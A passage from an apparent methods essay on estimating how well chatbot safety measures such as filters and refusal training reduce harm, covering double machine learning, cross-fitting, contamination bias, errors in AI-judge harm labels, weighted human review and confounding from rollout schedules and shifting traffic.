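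The confidence interval is valid only if the bias shrinks faster than the standard error, which is proportional to n^(−1/2). The usual sufficient condition is that both nuisance functions' errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), since their product then shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). One error may shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough to keep the product within that bound.

This requirement is far weaker than the one for regression adjustment, but it is still not trivial to meet. According to Ahrens and colleagues, proofs that particular models meet it assume things about the data, such as that only a few features matter or that the harm rate changes smoothly. Many of the proofs do not cover off-the-shelf software with default settings. If the function is high-dimensional and has no simplifying structure, no known method learns it fast enough.

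Ahrens and colleagues revisited a study of an online labour market that used the text of job postings as control variables. They found that reasonable choices of machine-learning model gave answers different enough to change the economic conclusion. Chat logs are also mostly text, so a company that reports a removal effect from one model should also report estimates from several others.

### Cross-fitting, step by step

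Orthogonality does not solve the memorisation problem. If the model has memorised a harmful outcome, it predicts that outcome closely, so Y − m(X) is too small and the correction shrinks. If the model reproduces every outcome in its training data, all the corrections are zero and AIPW gives the same estimate as regression adjustment.

Cross-fitting avoids this by scoring each conversation with models that did not train on it. For a safety log with two measures, the procedure is as follows:

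1. Randomly divide the users into five groups, called folds. Keep all of a user's conversations in the same fold.
2. Set the first fold aside. On the other four, train a model to predict harm under each combination and another to predict which combination a conversation gets.
3. Apply these models to the first fold, so that every conversation in it has four predicted harm rates and four propensities.
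4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other folds set aside in turn.
5. Compute the four AIPW scores for each conversation and combine them into the quantity of interest, such as the additive interaction.
6. Average that quantity over all conversations. This is the estimate.
7. For each user, add up the differences between that user's values and the estimate, and square the total. Add the squares across users, take the square root, and divide by the number of conversations. This is the standard error, and the 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

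The rotation uses every conversation for both training and estimation, so it wastes little data. The standard error in step 7 does not account for the estimation of the nuisance functions. Orthogonality and cross-fitting together justify this simplification if the rate condition holds.

Grouping by user matters in steps 1 and 7 because one person trying to extract malware might hold 50 similar conversations in a week. If some of them were in the training folds and the rest in the fold set aside, the model's predictions could again rely on memorised data, in this case about that person. Treating the 50 as independent would also make the standard error too small. Grouping by user may still not be enough if a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past the safeguards) spreads between users. Ahrens and colleagues point to extensions for data that cluster in several ways at once.

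Randomly dividing the data into folds adds some noise to the estimates. In one of their examples, on the effect of hospital admission on medical spending, five random divisions of about 400 observations gave estimates from $3,204 to $3,486, a range of roughly 30 percent of a standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure several times and reporting the median estimate. To calculate its standard error, they add each run's squared standard error to the squared distance between that run's estimate and the median, then take the square root of the median of these sums. Large differences between runs are a warning sign, often of poor overlap or an unstable model.

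### What each ingredient contributes

Ahrens and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately in a simulation. They began with 9,915 real observations of American households, from a study of how eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan affects savings. They then generated 10,000 artificial versions in which they knew the true average effect, about $6,889. Every method used random forests with the same settings:

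| Method | Orthogonal score | Cross-fitting | Bias | 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Double machine learning (AIPW) | Yes | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |
| AIPW | Yes | No | $142 | 91.1% |
| Regression adjustment | No | Yes | $595 | 83.4% |
| Regression adjustment | No | No | $644 | 81.5% |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | No | Yes | $756 | 85.1% |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | No | No | $747 | 85.3% |

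A 95 percent interval should contain the true effect 95 percent of the time, and only the full method came close. Most of the improvement came from orthogonality. Regression adjustment was slightly more precise than double machine learning, but its bias was about as large as the typical random variation in its estimates, so its intervals missed the true effect more than three times as often as they should. The comparison favours the four non-orthogonal versions, because their intervals use the true spread of the estimates across the simulations, which a real analyst would not know.

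Cross-fitting can matter much more than it does in this table. The same paper simulates an instrumental-variable problem, where the analyst estimates an effect using only the variation in treatment that comes from outside variables, called instruments. The simulation had 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, only six of them useful. The true effect was zero, and the score was orthogonal both with and without cross-fitting. With boosted trees and no cross-fitting, the average estimate was 0.37, and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contained the true effect. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02, and 95.9 percent of the intervals contained it. A log with thousands of text features, most of them irrelevant, seems closer to this case than to the savings study, which had only a handful of household characteristics.

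The two simulations show that both ingredients are needed, but neither involves a rare yes-or-no outcome like harm. A company would have to run its own simulation, with its own harm rates and propensities, to find out how well its intervals perform.

### The partially linear shortcut

Many introductions to double machine learning begin with a simpler version, and software makes it easy to run. It assumes the partially linear model

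Y = θD + g(X) + noise,

where D is 1 if the filter is on and 0 if it is off, g(X) is any function of the recorded features, and θ is the filter's effect. The analyst predicts both harm and filter status from the features alone, and a regression of the leftover harm on the leftover filter status gives θ. This estimator is also orthogonal, and it works with cross-fitting in the same way.

The partially linear model is practical because it never divides a single conversation's outcome by a tiny propensity, but it assumes that the filter has the same effect in every conversation. When that assumption is false, the method still gives a weighted average of the effects, but the data determine the weights. Each kind of conversation is weighted in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its propensity, the probability that the filter is on.

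In the flagged-accounts example, p is 0.1 for ordinary accounts and 0.9 for flagged ones, so p(1 − p) is 0.09 for both and the estimate happens to equal the correct 0.29 points. If the company had instead filtered 99 percent of flagged accounts, p(1 − p) would fall to 0.0099 for them, and they would make up only 1.2 percent of the total weight despite producing 10 percent of the traffic. The estimate would then be 0.988 × 0.10 + 0.012 × 2.00 = 0.12 points. This is a correct average for the conversations whose treatment was uncertain, but it would mislead a company that wanted to know the filter's average effect across all its traffic, which is still 0.29 points.

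### Contamination between measures

With several measures, the shortcut has a worse problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, show that each treatment's coefficient can absorb part of the other treatments' effects, even when the analyst has controlled for every confounder. Their illustration is a simplified version of Project STAR, a trial in Tennessee that assigned pupils to small classes, to regular classes with a teaching aide, or to regular classes without one. Imagine two schools of equal size:

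| | Small class | Aide | Neither | True effect of small class | True effect of aide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| School A | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| School B | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 | 1 |

Assignment is random within each school, and the regression controls for the school. Small classes have no effect on anyone, yet their coefficient is about −0.47, nearly half the size of the aide's benefit in School B.

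To isolate the effect of small classes, the regression removes the part of the small-class variable that the aide variable predicts. The two variables are negatively correlated because a pupil with an aide is never in a small class. The correlation is weak in School A (about −0.2) and strong in School B (about −0.8), but a linear regression removes the same average relation in both schools. What remains of the small-class variable is still correlated with having an aide, positively in School A and negatively in School B. These two errors would cancel if the aide worked equally well in both schools. Because the aide works only in School B, the regression subtracts part of the aide's benefit from the small-class coefficient.

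A more flexible g(X) does not remove the bias, because the bias comes from how the regression separates the treatments from each other. The bias disappears if the treatments are independent of each other within each group. A company that wants to estimate the additive interaction between a filter and a second measure cannot meet this condition, even if it switches the two independently. The regression needs a third term for conversations where both are on, and that term always depends on the other two.

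In the flagged-accounts example, suppose the company also uses a second measure that has no effect, so its true interaction with the filter is zero. The company enables it independently of the filter but at the same rates, 10 percent for ordinary accounts and 90 percent for flagged ones. A regression with terms for the filter, the second measure, both together and the account type estimates the interaction at −0.67 percentage points. That is more than twice the size of the filter's average effect, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the second measure makes the filter much stronger.

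Flagged accounts produce 90 percent of the conversations with both measures on, but 10 percent of those with only the filter on. The filter prevents 2 harms per 100 conversations on flagged accounts and 0.1 on ordinary ones. The account-type term adjusts for how much harm each type of account produces, but not for how much of it the filter prevents, so the filter's larger effect on flagged accounts looks like a benefit of combining the measures. AIPW avoids this because it estimates the harm rate for each combination of measures separately. It would estimate a rate of 0.29 percent with the filter on and 0.58 percent with it off, whether or not the second measure is on, so the estimated interaction would be zero.

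Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed nine studies and found significant contamination bias in two of the three observational studies and none of the six randomised trials. In Project STAR, the effects varied between schools, but the assignment rates varied too little to cause much bias. Safety logs are likely to resemble the observational studies, because companies often apply their measures more heavily to traffic they consider risky.

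### Three remedies and their overlap requirements

The most direct remedy is to estimate the harm rate under each combination for the whole population, as AIPW does. A regression that lets every treatment's effect vary with every control variable would also work if it is flexible enough. Both need overlap for every kind of conversation, a demanding condition that failed in six of the nine studies Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined.

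Another option is to run a separate regression comparing each combination with the baseline, after dropping all other conversations. The effects of other combinations then cannot contaminate the coefficient. The method requires only that some kinds of conversation have a reasonable chance of receiving either the combination or the baseline, and it gives those the most weight. However, each comparison describes a different population. The filter's effect might be estimated mostly from ordinary accounts and the joint effect mostly from flagged ones, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful interaction.

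For interactions, the best compromise is probably the third remedy, which uses the same weights for every combination. If all combinations are of equal interest, each conversation's weight is proportional to

1 / (1/e₁₁ + 1/e₁₀ + 1/e₀₁ + 1/e₀₀),

where the four e's are its propensities. A conversation with a 25 percent chance of each combination gets a weight of 1/16. If one combination has a 1 percent chance and the other three have 33 percent each, the weight is about 1/109, or roughly a seventh as much. Conversations for which any combination is nearly impossible therefore count for almost nothing. The four weighted harm rates all describe the same traffic, so the analyst can add and subtract them.

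The company estimates the interaction among conversations that could plausibly have had any combination of mitigations. If it always runs the full stack on its riskiest users, those users will hardly count, and the company should say so when it reports the result. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest plotting the weights to see who is missing. They also suggest combining the weights with an outcome model to protect against a wrong propensity model, but leave the details to future research.

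### Balancing weights for several measures

All of these methods except the regressions begin by estimating propensities. Five measures require 32 propensities for each conversation, one for each combination of measures, and a small error in a small propensity can change a weight greatly. Yu and Ding skip this step and choose the weights directly, so that the weighted log resembles an experiment in which every combination is equally common and has the same mix of conversations.

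Yu and Ding's main finding is that the weights must balance the other measures as well as the conversations' features. Suppose an analyst weights the log so that conversations with and without the filter have the same mix of topics, countries and account types. If the company usually enabled the filter together with refusal training, the filtered group would still have training on more often, and the comparison would attribute some of training's effect to the filter. If a measure's effect may vary between conversations, the weights must also balance products of features and measures, such as the share of conversations that come from flagged accounts and have training on. Among the non-negative weights that meet these conditions, Yu and Ding choose the set with the smallest sum of squares, which limits how far the estimate can depend on a few conversations.

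In simulations with three treatments, five covariates and 1,000 observations, regression was slightly more accurate than this method when the treatments had the same effect on everyone. When the effects varied, the weights that balanced products of covariates and treatments gave the smallest errors, even if the assumed outcome model was wrong.

They also applied it to survey data on 2,003 American women to estimate how exposure to four common chemicals affects heart rate. The weighted analysis estimated that two of the chemicals raised heart rate by about 1.7 and 2.1 beats per minute, with 95 percent intervals that excluded zero. A regression on the same data found no significant effects, with intervals about three to four times as wide. The true effects are unknown, so the example cannot show which analysis was right. Neither method found a significant interaction between any two chemicals.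 This is discouraging for a company that wants to know how its measures interact, because even the weighted analysis, the more precise of the two, had intervals about 3 beats per minute wide for the interactions, as wide as those for the main effects.

The method suits a log with a modest number of well-chosen features. The analyst has to list in advance the features and products to balance, and the list grows quickly. With five measures, pairwise interactions and 100 features, a single effect requires 3,000 balance conditions. Text makes the choice harder because it is not obvious which aspects of a conversation need balancing. AIPW with a language model as the predictor leaves that choice to the training process, but the result then depends on how well the model learned. Where both methods are feasible, agreement between them would be reassuring, since they can go wrong in different ways.

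### Confounders outside the log

None of these methods removes confounding from factors that the log does not record. The derivation of the AIPW bias assumed that, among similar conversations, those that got combination a had the same average outcome that all of them would have had under a. That assumption is false if the company gave the filter to riskier users for reasons missing from the log. AIPW and balancing weights both rely on it, so agreement between them does not rule out this bias.

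Suppose the log in the flagged-accounts example had no field for flags and nothing else that revealed them. The models would learn only the misleading overall harm rates, 1.05 percent with the filter and 0.25 percent without, and would still pass every test on held-out data. AIPW would then estimate that the filter raises the harm rate by 0.80 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.96, even though the filter lowers the rate by 0.29 points.

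## Rare harms and imperfect harm labels

Even if the log records every confounder, the analyst still needs enough harmful conversations to compare and has to know which conversations were harmful. The first is difficult because harm is rare, and the second because companies usually have another AI model do the labelling, and its labels are imperfect.

### How many conversations an interaction takes

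Take a randomised trial that puts n conversations under each combination in the filter-and-training example. An estimated harm rate p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is very close to p/n when harm is rare. The additive interaction combines four rates from separate conversations, so its variance is the sum of the four variances, including those of the rates it subtracts:

(0.0010 + 0.0004 + 0.0003 + 0.0002)/n = 0.0019/n.

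For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 percent significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The interaction is 50 per 100,000, or 0.0005, so

n = 2.8² × 0.0019/0.0005² ≈ 60,000

conversations per combination, or 240,000 in total. If every rate were 100 times lower, the variance would be 100 times smaller but the squared effect would be 10,000 times smaller, and n would rise to about 6 million. Either trial would record about 114 harms, only 12 of them under the full stack. Precision depends on the number of harms far more than on the number of conversations.

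The same calculation for other effects gives:

| Quantity | Harms per 100,000 | Conversations per combination |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter's effect without training | 60 | 30,000 |
| Additive interaction | 50 | 60,000 |
| Filter's removal effect | 10 | 390,000 |

A company that already runs both measures mostly wants the removal effect, which is the most expensive of the three.

Logs are less efficient than this trial because deployments rarely split traffic evenly. If 85 percent of conversations get the full stack and 5 percent get each of the other three combinations, the number of conversations needed to estimate the interaction rises from 240,000 to about 1.1 million, even with random assignment.

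Propensities that vary between kinds of conversation can reduce precision more. In the flagged-accounts example, 82,000 conversations ran without the filter. Their effective sample size is 50,000 by Kish's common formula, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. This overstates the precision of the harm estimate, because the 1,000 flagged conversations in this group have nine times the weight of the others and a much higher harm rate. The estimate is only about as precise as one from 14,000 randomly assigned conversations. Pinterest samples posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), it monitors the number of violating posts in its samples as well as the effective sample size.

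Precision also falls when the same users appear repeatedly. Suppose the company assigns combinations by account and every harmful user produces five harms. The trial's 114 harms then come from about 23 people, so the variance is five times as large and the trial needs 300,000 conversations per combination.

In an observational log, rare harms also weaken the harm predictor. With 12 harms under the full stack, each round of five-fold cross-fitting would train on about ten of them, too few for a model to learn much about harmful text. The propensity model can learn from every conversation, because each one got some combination of mitigations, so removing confounding has to depend mostly on that model.

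### False flags and missed harms

Labelling errors can matter more than a shortage of data. Dobi and colleagues attribute day-to-day variation in many of Pinterest's policy areas more to labelling decisions and changes in topic than to sampling error.

A model that labels conversations is called a judge. If it catches a share r of true harms and wrongly flags a share f of harmless conversations, then

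measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

When harm is rare, the false-flag rate f matters most. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true harm rate and the false-flag rate are both 0.1 percent, so about half of what the judge flags is harmless. In the filter-and-training example, the same judge would report about 200 harms per 100,000 with no measures on, when the true number is 100.

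The next table compares a judge that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations with one that misses a fifth of harms:

| Filter | Training | True harms | Judge with false flags | Judge with missed harms |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Off | Off | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| On | Off | 40 | 140 | 32 |
| Off | On | 30 | 130 | 24 |
| On | On | 20 | 120 | 16 |
| Additive interaction | | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Ratio interaction | | 1.67 | 1.32 | 1.67 |

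False flags that occur at the same rate in every combination cancel when the analyst subtracts one rate from another, but they distort ratios. They make the filter alone appear to leave 70 percent of harms (140 of 200) when it really leaves 40 percent. Missed harms shrink every difference by a fifth but don't change the ratios. Even when false flags cancel, they add noise, which here raises the sample needed for the interaction from 60,000 to about 185,000 conversations per combination.

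Choosing a judge usually means trading off missed violations against false flags. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared automated safety judges on 35,508 responses to Chinese-language questions and found that none was best on every metric. For rare violations, Pinterest writes its judge's instructions to minimise false flags while keeping the share of violations the judge catches above a set level.

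### Measures that change the judge's errors

False flags cancel out of comparisons between combinations of mitigations only if they are equally common under every combination. Suppose refusal training prevents no harm but cuts false flags from 100 to 50 per 100,000. The measured harm rate then falls from 200 to 150 per 100,000, so refusal training appears to prevent 50 harms per 100,000.

Refusal training could plausibly change how often a judge mislabels replies. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, checks its judge against human labels on 500 replies. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added harmless related text, such as an explanation of the danger. Training a model to refuse in one sentence could eliminate these false flags without making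 any reply safer, whereas training it to explain its refusals could create more of them and hide a real benefit.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gives a measured example, although it studies a product feature rather than a safeguard. It compares AI assistants' replies to the same 855 requests with and without memory of earlier work. Memory raised the share of unsafe replies by 11.0 percentage points according to human labels, but by 20.2 points according to an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge missed only 6 of the 260 unsafe replies, but the share of safe replies it wrongly flagged rose from 4.5 percent without memory to 16.5 percent with it, often because it mistook routine professional work for a violation. The judge was an older model, and a newer one might do better. But high overall agreement with humans would not rule out the problem, since this judge agreed with them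 on 95 percent of replies without memory and 87 percent with it.

### A judge with the filter's blind spots

The most misleading judge is one that misses the same requests as the filter, perhaps because the company built both from the same model. If the overlap is complete and the judge never flags a harmless conversation, it reports:

| Filter | Training | True harms | Harms the judge reports |
|---|---|---:|---:|
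| Off | Off | 100 | 60 |
| On | Off | 40 | 0 |
| Off | On | 30 | 10 |
| On | On | 20 | 0 |

The filter looks perfect because reported harm drops to zero whenever it is on. The estimates of its absolute effects happen to be correct, at 60 without training and 10 with it, and so is the estimated interaction of 50. But the removal effect of training appears to be zero when it is really 20. A company that trusted the judge might drop the training, which would double harms from 20 to 40 while the judge still reported none.

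Results from Pinterest show a milder version. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a live trial that filtered out posts with high model scores for either of two content categories. The estimated fall in users' exposure was 27 percent for one category and 36 percent for the other when based on the same scores, but 19 and 24 percent when based on separate labels from a language model. The authors consider the two measures to agree in sign and magnitude, and chance could explain part of the gap. Still, the score-based estimate was larger for both categories, as one would expect when a company uses the same scores to filter posts and to measure the filter's effect.

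Using a judge from another company helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of judge.

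Neither study measured safety labels, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit content such as violence. A filter built from a similar model could well have the same weakness. It is useful to send a conversation to a human when two judges disagree, but their agreement is only weak evidence that both are right.

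### Harm after the conversation

Even a perfect judge can label only what is in the transcript. A user who gets a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email may never send it, or may send it to thousands of people. A helpline link might help someone the next day without changing whether the chatbot's reply counted as harmful, so its measured effect would be zero. If a filter blocks a request and the user takes it to another chatbot, the harm looks prevented in the log but may still have happened.

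The harm rate is therefore a surrogate outcome, a proxy that is easier or quicker to observe than the outcome of interest. A fall in the proxy is good evidence about a safety measure only to the extent that real harm falls too. Human reviewers cannot check this by reading the same transcripts, so the company would need information from outside the log, such as follow-up surveys or reports from victims.

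### Human review with known probabilities

Human review of a random sample can reveal errors in the labels, but reviewers should not see the judge's answer before giving their own. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a classifier of AI security incidents against 1,200 human-labelled records and used blind labelling so that the labellers would not repeat the classifier's mistakes.

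Simple random sampling is slow, however. At the full stack's rate of 20 per 100,000, reviewers would read 5,000 conversations on average to find one harm. A better design reviews more of the flagged conversations and weights the results to compensate. Suppose a million conversations contain 1,000 harms, and the judge catches 80 percent of harms and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations:

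| | Conversations | Harms | Share reviewed | Harms found, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 800 | 1 in 2 | 400 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 998,200 | 200 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 100 |

The weighted total is 400 × 2 + 2 × 100 = 1,000, which is correct. The standard error is about 14 harms per 100,000 conversations, compared with 30 if reviewers had read the same number of conversations at random. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the harms that the judge missed, which a company would not find if it reviewed only flagged conversations. Finding three of these missed harms instead of two would raise the estimated rate from 100 to 110 per 100,000.

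When Pinterest sampled posts by both risk score and number of views, it found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts for the same labelling budget as when it sampled by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent. With very aggressive use, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use, because a few low-scoring posts had very large weights.

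### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

The simplest correction estimates r and f from conversations that both humans and the judge have labelled, then solves the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate the two error rates for a model judge. Estimating them once and reusing them for every combination of mitigations can increase the bias. In the earlier example, refusal training prevents no harm but halves false flags. If the judge catches 80 percent of harms, the measured rates are 180 before training and 130 after, so the training appears to prevent 50 harms. If the analyst corrects both rates using the false-flag rate from before training, they become about 100 and 37.5, and the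 false benefit grows to 62.5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case with real models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Both 95 percent intervals excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. This is a reason to collect human labels under every combination of mitigations in a safety stack.

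Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's rate across all conversations and subtracts the judge's average error in a human-labelled sample. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to ranking systems and validates it on a production trial. The method's estimate is unbiased if the human-labelled sample is representative, but it is not always precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula. For the judge in the review example, with m randomly chosen human labels and practically unlimited machine labels, the variance is about 0.0012/m. Using only the human labels gives a lower variance, 0.0010/m.

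A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving an unreliable judge less weight. With the best weight here, about 0.44, the variance is 0.00064/m, equivalent to having 55 percent more human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate human labels for each model gave the correct sign but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

Design-based supervised learning also works with oversampling. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, train a model to predict the human label from the machine label and other features. If g is that prediction, Y the human label and π the probability of human review, the corrected label is

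g + (Y − g)/π if a human reviewed the conversation,

g if not.

This has the same form as the AIPW score, with the chance of review, π, in place of the propensity. The company sets π, so it knows π exactly, and the correction is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the machine labels are.

Correcting machine labels with human labels mainly makes confidence intervals more reliable. On a misinformation dataset with 100 human labels, Egami and colleagues found that 95 percent intervals from uncorrected machine labels contained the true share less than 1 percent of the time. Correction raised this to 96 percent. The typical error with corrected labels was 4.3 points, modestly better than the 5.0 from human labels alone. Frauen and colleagues list the size of such gains in practice as an open question.

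To combine this with double machine learning, the analyst replaces Y in the AIPW score with the corrected label. The score then divides the reviewer's correction by the product of the review probability and the propensity. If a reviewer finds a harm in an unflagged conversation with a 1 in 100 chance of review and a propensity of 0.25, that conversation adds about 400 to the total for its combination. With a propensity of 0.01, it adds about 10,000, enough to raise the estimated harm rate in a log of a million conversations by a percentage point. The company can reduce this problem by reviewing more of the conversations that got an unlikely combination, with review rates roughly inversely proportional to the propensity.

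All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. If reviewers wrongly flag 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, they add 50 false harms per 100,000, more than twice the full stack's true rate. Reviewers mark few conversations as harmful, so a second reading of each one would remove many of these errors with little extra work. The human labels also have to come from the traffic under study. Egami and colleagues exclude cases where the target documents are not available for labelling, so a company that checked its judge on last month's conversations may need to check it again on this month's.

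## Rollout schedules and changes in traffic mix

Double machine learning compares similar conversations that received different combinations of mitigations. In most logs, those differences come from the rollout schedule, so what a company can learn depends on when it turned on each mitigation and for whom.

### Launching together and launching in turn

If a company switches on two measures for everyone at the same time, the log contains only two of the four combinations, neither measure and both. In the filter-and-training example, harms drop from 100 to 20 per 100,000 conversations, and only this joint effect of 80 can be estimated from the log. Randomly assigning the two measures as a pair would make the estimate more trustworthy, but it would not show how much of the drop came from each measure. *Prevention Science and Health Equity* describes a trial of this kind, the Communities That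 Care study, which randomised communities to a package of family and school programmes or to no programme. The trial measured the package's effect on youth substance use and delinquency, but its design could not show the effect of any single programme.

Launching in turn gives more information. Suppose the company adds the filter first and the training a month later, and nothing else changes. Harms drop from 100 to 40 and then to 20, so the filter alone prevents 60 and training prevents another 20 once the filter is on. Training alone never occurred. If it would have left x harms, the additive interaction is 20 − 40 − x + 100 = 80 − x, and the analyst has to assume a value for x:

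| Assumption about training alone | Harms it would leave | Additive interaction |
|---|---:|---:|
| It prevents 20 harms, as it does with the filter on | 80 | 0 |
| It halves harms, as it does with the filter on | 50 | +30 |
| True value in the example | 30 | +50 |

The log fits all three rows equally well, however many conversations it holds. It has data on the removal effect of training, because training was added last, but not on the removal effect of the filter. A company that launches five measures one after another observes only 6 of the 32 combinations and one of the five removal effects.

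Economists face the same problem when two policies change at once. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 and also cut its sales tax from 7 to 6 percent, which complicates a famous study of the wage rise. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* (Tsai, 2024) shows that a second event can bias such a study through its own effect, if it reaches the treated and comparison groups unequally, and through its interaction with the first event. Tsai's estimator removes the first bias but assumes that the interaction is zero. Tsai used it to account for the expansion of Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, in data on American states between 2010 and 2020. The estimated effect of a minimum wage rise on teenage employment a year later shrank from −2.97 to −1.09 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

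The layers of a safety stack often stop the same harms, so "no interaction" is a poor assumption for them, though it may be reasonable for wages and health insurance.

### When the date decides the treatment

The calculation above assumed that nothing else changed between launches. Suppose a filter is off for everyone until 1 March and on for everyone afterwards. If the analyst adjusts for the date, every propensity is 0 or 1 and there is no overlap, because all conversations from the same day have the same filter status. If the analyst leaves the date out, the estimate includes the effects of everything else that changed around 1 March. Deleting the timestamp may not restore overlap, since a good text model can often predict the date from the events that users mention.

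When a change reaches everyone at once, the usual design is an interrupted time series. The analyst fits a trend to the outcome before the change, extends it, and compares it with what happened next. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluating state policies, gives the central assumption that the outcome's level and trend would have continued without the change. That is hard to believe of a chatbot that gets new features every few weeks.

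A shorter before-and-after comparison leaves less time for other changes. Detecting the filter's removal effect of 10 harms per 100,000 takes about 390,000 conversations on each side of the launch, which a service with a million conversations a day collects in about nine hours. But the two nine-hour periods cover different times of day, so their traffic comes from different countries. Users also won't have learned how to get around the filter yet.

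### A useless measure that seems to work

A change in the traffic mix can produce a large fall in harm without any help from the measure. Suppose that risky chats end in harm 1 percent of the time and all others 0.01 percent of the time. The company launches a measure that does nothing, and in the same month the risky share of traffic drops from 10 to 5 percent:

| | Share before | Harm rate before | Share after | Harm rate after |
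|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky chats | 10% | 1.00% | 5% | 1.00% |
| Other chats | 90% | 0.01% | 95% | 0.01% |
| All chats | 100% | 0.109% | 100% | 0.0595% |

The overall harm rate falls by 45 percent. If the log identifies the two segments, the analyst can correct for the change in mix by applying the new harm rates to the old mix. This gives 0.10 × 1.00 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109 percent, which equals the original rate, so the analyst concludes that the measure had no effect.

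Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, extend this kind of correction to many features at once. They build on a technique from wage-gap research that splits the difference between two groups into a part that their characteristics explain and an unexplained part. The groups can be two time periods. In the example, the change in traffic mix explains the whole fall of 49.5 harms per 100,000.

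Their framework also makes explicit the choice of which traffic mix an estimate describes. If the measure had halved harm in risky chats, it would prevent 25 harms per 100,000 in the new mix but would have prevented 50 in the old one. Both figures are correct, so the company has to report the mix along with the figure.

The method requires every kind of conversation to occur in both periods, so it cannot use conversations from a product that launched after the filter. The unexplained part equals the measure's effect only if nothing else changed harm within a segment. If a new jailbreak spread among risky users in the same month, the unexplained part also includes the jailbreak's effect.

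The correction fails when the log does not identify the segments. With no information about risk, the analyst is left with the full 45 percent. Partial information helps less than one might expect. Suppose an automatic tag catches 80 percent of risky chats and wrongly marks 5 percent of the others:

| | Share before | Harm rate before | Share after | Harm rate after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tagged | 12.5% | 0.644% | 8.75% | 0.463% |
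| Untagged | 87.5% | 0.033% | 91.25% | 0.021% |

Applying the new rates to the old mix gives 0.076 percent, so the useless measure still appears to reduce harm by 30 percent. Harm also falls in both groups because each now contains a smaller share of risky chats, which the tag cannot detect. An analyst could easily take this fall as confirmation that the measure works.

Adjusting for traffic mix can also remove a real effect. If a filter drives away people who want malware, the share of risky traffic falls because of the filter, and holding the mix constant leaves that benefit out of the estimate. A partial remedy is to follow a fixed set of accounts from before the launch and count harms per account, with zeros for accounts that become inactive, though some of those users may have moved to another chatbot.

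### Why the mix changes

Many ordinary events can change who uses a chatbot and for what:

| Cause | Likely change in traffic | Fields that may record it |
|---|---|---|
| New product, such as a coding tool | Many more low-risk conversations | Product |
| New price tier | More new and casual users | Tier, age of account |
| News event | A burst of questions on one topic, some of them risky | Text, date |
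| Bans | Fewer persistent offenders, some of whom return with new accounts | Earlier flags, but only on the old accounts |
| Migration between providers | People arrive after another company has blocked them | Usually none |

A new product is the easiest of these changes to handle because the analyst can study each product separately. Migration from a rival service is the hardest because users turned away by the rival's tighter filters arrive as new accounts with no history and look like any other newcomers.

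Safeguards and new models also tend to launch together. Claude Fable 5 launched with its safeguards enabled for every user, so a comparison with earlier months would combine the effects of the safeguards, the new model, and any new users it attracted.

### Designs that vary the measures within a period

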